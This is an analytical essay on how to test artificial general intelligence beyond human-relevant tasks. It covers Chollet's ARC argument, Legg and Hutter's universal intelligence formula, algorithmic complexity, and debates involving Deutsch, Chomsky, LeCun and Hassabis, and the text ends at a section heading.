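# Evaluating general intelligence beyond human-relevant tasks

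## What a test of general intelligence has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle a very wide range of problems, as people can, whereas most software handles only the few its engineers had in mind. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and what counts as handling a problem, so they also disagree about how to test for AGI. But most of their tests use tasks that people already know how to do or already want done, such as exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles, and games.

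Evolution did not prepare humans to study bacteria, which are too small to see, or stars, which are too far away to visit. People still developed microbiology and astronomy, using lenses, records and argument. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, defines general intelligence as "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics" and other sciences that evolution never selected anyone for. GreaterWrong's reference entry *General intelligence* contrasts this ability with instinct. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver able to build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb inside it.

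A test of this wider power would check whether a system could make sense of a domain that nobody had prepared it for. Grading is difficult because the people who set the test need to know how the domain works, which means it is not beyond human understanding. They can invent a world and keep its laws secret, use real science that the system has not read about, or wait for the system to discover something and check it afterwards, but each of these methods can fail.

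*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that nobody yet has a mature formal account of generality, though people can see that it comes in degrees. The essay advises paying more attention to how much something learns than to how much it knows.

### Tasks, skill and what feeds it

A *task* is a problem with a way of scoring the answers. In chess, the positions are the situations, the moves are the responses, and the result is the score. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a task more precisely as having a current state, a rule that produces the next situation from that state, a rule that scores the response and returns some feedback, and a rule that updates the state.

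A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a common score, so anyone can rerun it and compare systems. François Chollet introduced one, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in a paper he wrote at Google. It began as 1,000 small puzzles, 400 for training and 600 for evaluation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

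*Skill* is performance on a particular task, however it was acquired. *General capability* is the ability to perform well on many different tasks, including ones the performer hasn't prepared for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives an example of how easily the two can be confused in a test. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well drive those three routes faster, so a test made up of them would put her ahead. Beth would do better if the test added a fourth destination or required a way round rush-hour traffic.

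Two things besides general capability can raise a score. *Priors* are relevant information that a system has before it starts a task, and *experience* is relevant new information that it receives while learning the task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on priors, because its engineers had programmed chess knowledge into it. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, relied on experience. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, though only in a version limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being allowed to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

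Chollet objects that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with enough of either ingredient. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which explains the thinking behind the benchmark's later versions, raises the same objection to a popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize accepts this as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence.

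*Scope* is the set of tasks over which someone claims a system is intelligent, together with the value they give each task. Without a scope, "more general" has no definite meaning. For example, the algorithms behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could also play excellent chess and Atari games, while the chess computer Deep Blue could not even play checkers. AlphaGo's algorithms are therefore much more general than Deep Blue if the scope is games, but the two are equal if it is household errands such as fetching milk from the store, because neither can do any of them.

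### New to whom, and a sign of what

*Generalization* means coping with something new, and it matters how new that thing is. A program trained on photographs of cats and dogs generalizes to new cases of a known task when it labels a new photograph. A household robot would generalize to new tasks if it could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and then take on chores that nobody had programmed.

It also depends on what the developers knew. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A given puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve that kind of puzzle and put the method into code. Chollet concludes that in such cases the developer is the one solving the test. *Developer-aware generalization* is a stricter standard that requires success on tasks that neither the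 system nor its developers had encountered. Humans meet this standard if one treats evolution as the developer, because people now deal with situations, such as those in microbiology, that none of their ancestors faced while the human brain was evolving.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Alfred Binet's test of 1905, the first modern intelligence test, gave children 30 short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights. Its results predicted how the children did at school, as Legg and Hutter recount in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). This gave psychologists some reason to think the test measured more than skill at those tasks.

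A task that indicates general intelligence in one kind of test-taker may not indicate it in another. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and strong play is a decent sign of a general ability to learn. Deep Blue's strong play was a sign of good engineering instead. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI systems will normally combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. An independent measure of intelligence is hard to find even for animals. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

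Even success in a hard science does not establish that a system is generally intelligent. MIRI suspects that someone could, in principle, build a narrow system that matches smart people across one hard science but lacks the machinery for reasoning about the others. MIRI also strongly expects that, in practice, general reasoners will reach that level first. But this is a forecast about engineering, and an evaluator with one impressive result in one field cannot rely on it much.

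### Algorithmic complexity

Formal definitions of intelligence lean heavily on one idea from computer science. Take two strings of 32 digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

01101110010100011101000010110100

"Write 01 sixteen times" describes the first. The second has no obvious description shorter than itself. *Algorithmic complexity*, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, turns this difference into a number. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the string on a fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as

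K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where U is the computer, p is a program that makes U print x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

Switching from one universal programming language to another changes K(x) by at most a constant, whatever x is, because each language can run the other's programs through a translator of fixed length. For a string of 32 digits, that constant can outweigh everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, therefore put little weight on exact values for single strings and treat the theory as one about what happens as strings get longer. A million alternating digits still need only a tiny program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly need one of about a million bits. Most strings are like the coin tosses because there are too few short programs to cover them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than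 ten bits shorter than the string itself.

No program can compute K(x) for every string, so the usual substitute in a test is a rough estimate, the string's size after compression with a program such as gzip. This estimate can be badly off. For example, gzip would barely compress the binary digits of π, which look patternless, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

Finding a short program that generates a long record of observations is much like finding a law of nature, which is why the idea recurs in this field. Ordinary intelligence tests already use a small version of it. In Raven's progressive matrices, the test-taker sees a sequence of shapes and picks the next one, and the right answer continues the simplest pattern that fits. But high complexity doesn't mean there is much to understand. A record of coin tosses is typically about as complex as a string of its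 length can be, yet it has no pattern to find. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way to split an object's description into a structural part and a random remainder, and a test of comprehension should target the structural part.

### Two families of definition

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formula adds up an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate. Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated scope, and his formula accounts for how much the system knew at the start and how much experience it needed. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* includes a map of AGI definitions with much the same contrast, between learning and doing, on one axis and the range of tasks, from universal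 down to economic, on the other.

The two families are closer than they sound. Legg and Hutter do not automatically rate an adult as more intelligent than a young child, even though the adult knows more and makes fewer mistakes. They argue that solving a hard problem at once is a matter of experience, and that solving it after unlimited time may take no intelligence, since trying a vast number of answers would work. They instead value learning as fast as the problem allows. The main difference is that Chollet's definition, unlike theirs, counts a system's prior knowledge against it.

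### The evaluator's decisions

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes an evaluation as a set of problems, a measure of performance on each, and a way to combine the results. This description covers the first two of the five decisions below, but a test meant to go beyond familiar tasks also requires the other three.

1. Which tasks count? The choice runs from human-relevant tasks, those that people can perform, recognise or value, to anything a computer could pose. Chollet thought in 2019 that only the human-relevant range allowed a meaningful assessment. Every later number depends on this choice.

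2. How should the evaluator score and weight the tasks? Suppose system A scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 on three tasks, and system B scores 0.6 on all of them. A wins on the average, 0.7 to 0.6. B wins on the worst case, 0.6 to 0.1. If the third task is the only unfamiliar one, the average buries the result that the evaluator was looking for. Scales cause trouble too, because a task with scores up to 10,000 will drown out a task with scores up to 1.

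3. How can the evaluator rule out preparation? Secrecy helps, but it usually protects the individual items and leaves the type of item in plain view, and the type was all that Evans needed. Another approach is to test learning directly. Legg and Hutter contrast static tests, which set one-off problems, with dynamic tests, in which the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each and watches how the test-taker adapts. Dynamic tests cost more and give the tester more chance to influence the outcome, though with machines a program can play the tester. They also bring in a confusion familiar from research on animals. A subject that nobody can instruct in words has to discover what the task is as well as solve it, and a low score does not reveal where it got stuck.

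4. What shows comprehension? Correct answers may come from something like Alice's memorised routes. The evaluator has to decide what more to demand, such as predictions under changed conditions, answers to what-if questions, an explanation, or success in a neighbouring domain.

5. How can anyone check the result? Other researchers should get the same score for the same system, and the score should predict something outside the test. Chollet asks benchmark designers to measure how well a system's score predicts its performance on a variety of tasks in the real world. For unfamiliar domains nobody has an equivalent of Binet's school results. Performance in further unfamiliar domains is probably the nearest thing.

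### Comprehensible to whom

Some people came to understand the stars and wrote down what they had understood so that others could understand them too. In human science, understanding something and explaining it to others usually go together, but an AI system can do one without the other.

A system makes a domain comprehensible *to itself* when it acquires a model that it can use far beyond the questions it practised on. Beth's map is such a model, since she can use it to reach a new destination, avoid traffic, or even lay out the streets of another town. An evaluator can test for such a model by asking new questions, without knowing what form the model takes.

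A system makes a domain comprehensible *to people* when they can adopt its understanding and use it themselves. To meet this standard, Beth would have to draw the map for a newcomer, and the newcomer would be part of the test. The evaluator has to find out whether people who study the system's account then predict and explain the domain better than people who have not seen it. That experiment is slower and more expensive, and the usual variation among human subjects affects its results.

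Success at predicting a domain is weak evidence of success at explaining it, and vice versa. A system might predict a domain perfectly without helping anyone else understand it, or summarize a textbook clearly and then fail on the first case the textbook leaves out. Asking for a proof along with the answer, which Hernández-Orallo mentions as a possible requirement, doesn't ensure that people will understand, since a machine may be able to check a proof that no person can follow. An evaluator can leave the newcomer out of the test if the claim is about the system's own general capability, but must include the newcomer if the claim is that the system could do for some new field what people did for microbiology.

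## Choosing the range of tasks: human concerns or anything at all

An evaluator must first decide whether to include problems that people cannot solve or would not care about. Chollet gave the best-known argument for leaving them out in the 2019 paper that introduced ARC. He holds that human intelligence is specialised, that any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that the human scope is the only one researchers can currently assess. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the others, and some have stronger evidence than others.

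### Chollet's argument for human tasks

Chollet starts from the finding in psychology that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*, for general. But these tests contain only tasks that people can perform, since nobody has a reason to include a question that everyone fails. Psychologists also judge a test by whether its scores predict things people value, such as success at school. So *g* could influence scores on every test ever written and still cover only a small part of what a mind might do.

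The *No Free Lunch* theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, gives one sense in which no mind could handle every possible task. It concerns search algorithms, which try options one at a time and use the results so far to choose the next. Averaged over every possible problem, all of these algorithms do equally well.

For example, if four closed boxes each contain either a coin or nothing, there are 16 possible fillings. A searcher wants to find a coin in as few openings as possible. With any method, the first opening finds a coin in 8 of the 16 fillings. The first coin turns up at the second opening in 4 fillings, at the third in 2 and at the fourth in 1, and the last filling has no coins. A rule such as "if this box is empty, skip the one next to it" makes no difference, because over all 16 fillings, knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others.

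Now suppose that whoever fills the boxes always puts exactly two coins in neighbouring boxes, so only three fillings are possible. A searcher who opens box 2 and then box 3 will find a coin by the second opening, while one who starts with the two end boxes may need a third. The first method now does better because it fits the structure of the problems.

The No Free Lunch theorem depends on counting every conceivable problem equally. Chollet points out that problems in our universe are not distributed that way, because its particular laws make it a "specialized environment". *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites supporting work by Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argued that physics favours exceptionally simple probability distributions, with a lot of symmetry and mostly local interactions, and that this is partly why fairly small neural networks can model natural data so well. A mind suited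 to those regularities could do well on an enormous range of real problems without violating the theorem, so the theorem does not show that human intelligence is narrow. Chollet uses it to ask whether g would carry over to every task in the universe, and he has other grounds for answering no.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If researchers tested people on a sprint, a marathon, a swim, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would correlate, and the researchers could extract a physical g factor. Nobody would conclude from this that a very fit person can handle any physical task. Human bodies evolved to run on the savanna, and Chollet finds it remarkable that they can also climb Everest, but they are useless in nearly all of the universe by volume. He thinks minds follow the same pattern.

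His examples of places where human bodies fail are the oceans, the surface of Venus, the atmosphere of Jupiter and interstellar space. People have put working instruments in all of them, by building machines rather than by improving their bodies. Soviet landers transmitted from Venus, the Galileo probe from inside Jupiter's atmosphere and Voyager 1 from interstellar space. The analogy is good evidence that evolution builds limited things, but it fails when a mind can get around its own limits by designing something else.

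Chollet also argues from human failures. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map. When there are few cities, people solve it quickly and almost perfectly by eye. When experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did much worse, and were beaten by the very crude rule of always going to the farthest city not yet visited. People are also excellent at navigating and packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively helpless in four. Chollet connects this with brain cells that evolved for finding one's way around a flat surface. He adds that people are bad at planning more than a few years ahead and at anything that needs a large working memory, such as multiplying two 10-digit numbers.

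These failures show real limits of unaided perception and memory, but they are much weaker evidence of limits on what people can understand. The farthest-city rule is a human invention, and anyone with a ruler can follow it. In the 1850s the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli used algebra to work out that four-dimensional space has exactly six regular convex solids, though he could not picture them any better than anyone else can. People can also multiply 10-digit numbers if they have a pencil and enough time.

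Chollet partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that pooling people over time or adding external resources makes humans more general, but that the increase "remains incremental" and falls fundamentally short of universality.

Chollet concludes that pursuing general intelligence in an absolute sense is unsound, because a claim of intelligence always needs a scope. He says human-relevant tasks are the only scope that researchers can meaningfully assess "at this time". Two sentences later he drops that qualification and writes, "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

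Chollet seems right that a test of intelligence needs a defined scope, but it is harder to conclude from his premises that the scope should be human tasks. He allows that engineers might build systems with a broader scope than humans have, and that such systems would be more intelligent than humans, so his reason for restricting the test must be that nobody could score abilities outside the human range. That was a fair description of the methods of 2019, but it isn't a permanent limit on measurement, and an evaluator can choose a scope other than human tasks or all possible tasks.

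### What microbes and stars show

A footnote is a small place to put microbiology and astronomy, since both are products of pooled minds and external resources.

In 1676 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper, wrote to the Royal Society about tiny living creatures he had seen in water through his homemade lenses. Robert Hooke confirmed the sighting a year later, but neither man knew what the creatures did. Nearly two centuries passed before Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch tied microbes to fermentation and disease. Koch needed stains, cultures grown on solid jelly, and rules for deciding whether a microbe caused a disease or was merely present. In the 1970s Carl Woese discovered a whole domain of life, the archaea, by comparing RNA sequences. Better eyesight would not have found them, because archaea look much like bacteria under a microscope.

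In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never find out. By 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had matched dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight with the bright lines that heated elements give off in a laboratory, which let astronomers start listing what the stars contain.

Human brains did not evolve noticeably in that time, and nothing in their evolution had rewarded knowledge of spectra. The simplest conclusion is that human intelligence is general, which is roughly the view behind the MIRI definition that mentions astrophysics. However, a list of the domains people have understood can only include domains people could understand. Yampolskiy compares this to a drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made the point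 as a tautology in a talk covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, saying that the problems people can think of are the ones they are able to think of. This is a good reason not to read too much into people's successes, though it is not evidence of any particular blind spot.

Perhaps, then, people are general only when they have tools, though the tools can't fully explain that generality, because people also invented the lenses and spectroscopes. No one working alone and without instruments would have got from looking at pond water to identifying the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes handing a task over to a machine from using the machine to extend one's own thinking, as when someone walking through a strange city looks up routes on a phone but decides which to take. Scientists use tools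 to extend their thinking a great deal.

The scientific achievement that an evaluator uses as a human baseline is the work of a community with instruments, libraries and two hundred years. No human achieved it in one hour without instruments or notes, so it is a mistake to test an AI system under those conditions and treat failure as proof that it lacks what humans have. The opposite mistake is to let the system read the science that the community eventually produced.

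A third possibility is that people stayed within the human range and translated pieces of the universe into it. A microscope turns a bacterium into a shape the eye can follow, and a spectroscope turns a star's chemistry into a row of lines that can be compared with another row. This describes the observations well but the theories less well, because some theories contradict what humans seem to assume from birth. Chollet's preferred account of those assumptions, known as Core Knowledge, includes the ideas that objects do not suddenly stop existing and do not act on each other at a distance. But Newton's gravity acts across empty space, and in quantum physics particles appear and vanish.

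Whether humans can do a task also depends on whether they have to do it with their senses alone or can use science. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerves, each with roughly one million fibres, and inserts a device that reconnects the fibres in a scrambled but fixed order. LeCun says that the child's visual cortex would never learn to see as well as a normal one, and he is probably right. But the problem looks quite tractable for a scientist who is given the same scrambled signal as data. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be about equally bright, so fibres whose signals rise and fall together were probably neighbours, and a computer can use that to rebuild much of the picture.

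Translation fits the history best, but people did the translating, and it was the hard part. When a test gives the system a tidy table with labelled columns, the test's designers have already done that part.

### Universal explainers and closed minds

Philosophers have argued over whether some domains could never be translated into human terms. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, thinks that people can come to understand anything that can be understood. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" and defends the phrase with the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that the human brain is universal in this sense. If so, another kind of mind could surpass it only in speed and memory, and people can add both by building machines. He also thinks that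 believing part of nature is beyond all explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural.

The doubtful step in Deutsch's argument is from running a program to understanding something. A clerk could follow a chess engine's instructions on paper and play superb moves without learning anything about chess. Deutsch can reply that understanding is also some kind of program, which a brain could run. That may be true, but being able to run a program doesn't help in finding it. A new laptop, for example, is a universal computer but produces no explanations.

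In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *problems*, which people know how to approach even if they haven't solved them, from *mysteries*, which human minds are not equipped to understand. He bases this distinction on biology. Children learn a language quickly from thin evidence because they bring so much innate structure to it, and Chomsky thinks people bring a comparable endowment to science. The structure that makes some ideas easy to grasp also rules out others. He often gives the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction.

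The philosopher Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness. In his essay *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), a mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, then considers how people could come to understand it. Introspection reveals consciousness but not the brain. The senses reveal the brain only as matter arranged in space, and McGinn argues that inference from what they reveal leads only to more things of that kind. He concludes that humans will never grasp the property, even though there is nothing magical about it.

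The last step looks the weakest, because physicists have repeatedly ended up with concepts unlike anything they could see. Chomsky answers that after Newton, scientists gave up on finding the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. An evaluator need not regret this change. If comprehending a domain means having a model one can use to predict, explain, answer what-if questions and handle new cases, then Newton's successors comprehended gravity, however strange it felt to them.

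Comte's example shows that a confident, specific claim of closure can collapse within a generation, but not that every such claim will. The fact that consciousness remains unexplained is weak evidence of closure, because every solved problem was once unexplained. A theory that predicts superbly but that able people still can't use after years of good teaching would strongly support Chomsky and McGinn, whether it came from a machine or anyone else. Without such a case, an evaluator has no good grounds for assuming either that people could follow whatever a system finds or that they couldn't.

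### The dispute within AI

One approach Chollet rejects is *universal psychometrics*, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed as the measurement of cognitive abilities across a "machine kingdom" of all cognitive systems, whether animal, human, machine, hybrid or group. He thinks human intelligence tests work because they are so highly specialised for humans, and therefore shouldn't be used for anything else. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives evidence for this. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small Perl program that did relatively well on many IQ tests. Nobody would call the program intelligent, so the tests don't measure the same thing in programs as in people.

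Their remedy is to keep the task identical and change only the *interface*, the form in which the subject receives the task and answers it. For example, Stephen Hawking would have done badly on a conventional timed test, and a psychologist would have attributed his low score to the test. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games* describes how researchers who compare species already use rewards and penalties instead of language, even to give instructions.

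However, it is hard to check a universal test without reference to humans. When an early prototype did not score people clearly higher than some simple learning algorithms, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that it did not measure intelligence properly. Their reaction was sensible, but it relied on human superiority to check a test that was not supposed to use humans as the standard. Chollet could fairly cite this episode in support of his position. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls the search for universal psychometrics a "colossally difficult endeavour", but also warns that simple adaptations of human experiments will fail on AI.

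Yampolskiy wants to separate AGI from human-level AI, two terms that many people use interchangeably. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general if any machine can learn something that no human can. He lists several candidates for such abilities. Software can estimate what a face looks like from a voice recording, recover a password from the sound of typing, and tell a person's age, sex and smoking status from a picture of the back of the eye. To show that a task is beyond humans, he suggests estimating how fast an average person could do it and checking whether they could finish in 120 years.

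Yampolskiy also notes that humans cannot learn animal "languages". Such examples show that human abilities have limits, but the standard behind them is nearly useless for grading, because an agent fails it if any other agent can do even one odd thing that it cannot. His suggestion that an AI could escape the No Free Lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms is wrong, because a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, and the theorem covers it too.

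In December 2025, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" and that people only seem general to themselves. His main example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, was chess. He said "we suck" at it because human memory is too small to search the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

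Hassabis granted that, under the No Free Lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a universal computer, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He was amazed that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

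Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confused anything, because they think humans are neither general nor universal. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They add that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions.

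There are 2^n possible combinations of n binary inputs. A yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. Three inputs give 256 functions. A million inputs, about as many as one eye provides, give 2^(2^1,000,000), where the exponent alone has 301,030 digits. A device with N bits of memory can represent at most 2^N different functions, so the share that a brain can represent is practically zero.

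But this is equally true of every computer that anyone will ever build. The argument makes all physical things equally narrow, so it can't show that humans are narrow in a way that would interest an evaluator. Almost all of those functions are also patternless, like the record of coin tosses in the last section, so a mind that misses them isn't missing anything it could have understood. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite problem, because it makes a cheap laptop as general as a person. His remark about inventing chess is much better, because it identifies something that people do and laptops don't, and an evaluator could try to test for it.

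Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They describe this as close to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call it general and reject his advice to benchmark against humans. They point out that systems that improve by playing against themselves can pass human level without imitating anyone, so human scores may be the wrong target.

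They also expect specialists to outperform generalists. If a designer spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, and an AI that folds proteins and also does laundry will probably be worse at folding proteins than one built only for that. This argument assumes that each task needs its own effort, but Beth's map in the last section shows that this is not always true. The authors accept that shared structure can help, though they add that tasks can also interfere with one another. An evaluator can measure how widely and how quickly a system adapts without deciding which design will perform best, which is a question for engineers.

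The larger difficulty for an evaluator is the word "useful". Goldfeder and colleagues include it to rule out an infinite number of pointless tasks, but they openly leave it undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possibilities. Either definition would make the choice of tasks depend on human concerns again. A panel applying either one in 1676 would surely also have excluded the most important case here, Leeuwenhoek's creatures, which had no known use for most of two centuries.

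### What each range can tell an evaluator

Tests built from *human tasks*, those that people already do, are easy to score, and the results can be compared with people's. Such a test can show that a system is useful. If the individual items are new enough, as in ARC, it can also show that the system learns well within the human range. Even a perfect score can't show how the system would perform outside that range.

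*Human-learnable tasks* are those that people could master with enough time and equipment, whether or not anyone has done so yet. Microbiology was human-learnable in 1600, although nobody could do any of it then. This is the natural range for testing whether a system can open up an unfamiliar domain, and it is wider than the one in Chollet's argument. An evaluator can invent a domain, keep its rules secret, and have some people try it to confirm that it can be learned. The time this takes limits the method. A domain that volunteers can learn in an afternoon is probably close to what human minds find easy, while one that would take a community fifty years is no use as a benchmark. Nor can the evaluator reliably say in advance which untouched domains are learnable. Comte thought people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but spectroscopy proved him wrong within three years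 of his death.

Tasks that no human can do can still be scored if the answer is available some other way. A program's prediction from a retinal image that a patient smokes can be checked against the patient's file, even if no doctor can see signs of smoking in the image. Similarly, the factors of a number that nobody could factor by hand can be checked by multiplying them. Success on tasks like these shows that human ability is not an upper limit, but it doesn't show generality, since a program trained on retinas may do nothing else. To judge generality, an evaluator would want to see one system learn many unrelated tasks of this sort with little preparation. Accurate predictions also don't show whether the system has an explanation, and people can't grade an explanation if they can't follow it.

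Failure is harder still to interpret. When a system fails a task that nobody has ever done, the system may be weak, or the data may be random, like a record of coin tosses, with no pattern to find. Human tasks avoid this problem because other people's success proves that there was something to find. In an invented world, the designer at least knows that there are laws. Where there is no designer, no record and no way to check an answer, Chollet is right, and nobody can score the task.

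## Scoring an agent across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter define an agent's *universal intelligence* as its performance across every environment a computer could simulate, the widest scope anyone has turned into a formula. The formula contains no human tasks, scores or judges, so it appears to directly answer Chollet's claim that assessment needs a human frame of reference. Tests that researchers have since built from it have had less encouraging results.

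### What the formula adds up

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to them. In each cycle of their interaction, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent sends back an action. Rewards replace instructions, as they do in research on animals.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can work out a better guess, so the game also rewards learning.

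The measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π), summed over every μ in E

where

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer can calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1
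- V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1
- K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment, in bits, on a chosen universal computer called the *reference machine*
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

The limit of 1 on total reward removes the need for a fixed rule for discounting later rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Any fixed discounting rule would favour one of them. Under the limit, each environment has its own schedule of rewards, which determines how much an agent gains by being patient.

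The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone continues with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence. They therefore weight simple environments heavily, so that agents that expect simple rules do well on average.

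*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection seems reasonable, because the razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and someone can accept it while still caring a great deal about how an agent performs in complex environments. The weights must shrink eventually, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity, but they don't have to halve with each additional bit of complexity.

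### How a narrow agent can win

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Agent A gets full reward in the simplest one and none in the other two. Agent B gets half the reward in the simplest and full reward in the other two.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
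| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.03125 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00098 |
| Total | | | | 0.25 | 0.157 |

A wins easily, although B copes with all three environments and A with only one. A plain average would have put B ahead, 0.83 to 0.33. To match A's weighted score, B would have to raise its reward in the simplest environment from 0.5 to about 0.87, or master 95 more environments like the 10-bit one. A single sum does not separate how well an agent performs from how many environments it performs well in, which is one reason Hernández-Orallo later proposed measuring generality separately.

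The weighting favors agents that do well in the simplest environments, whether or not they are narrow. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, then takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue cannot exploit even the simplest patterns in other environments. The basic learner therefore scores higher.

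How much the simplest environments matter overall depends on how many complex ones there are. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the roughly 16 environments of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. This estimate assumes that the total weight at each level of complexity halves with every added bit, which is not true on every reference machine. They also say that a genius who was not very good at simple things would score badly, a point that doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

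AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in earlier work, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI is an elegant ideal, but no computer can run it exactly, and evaluators need a test that real agents can take.

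### Two ways to make it testable

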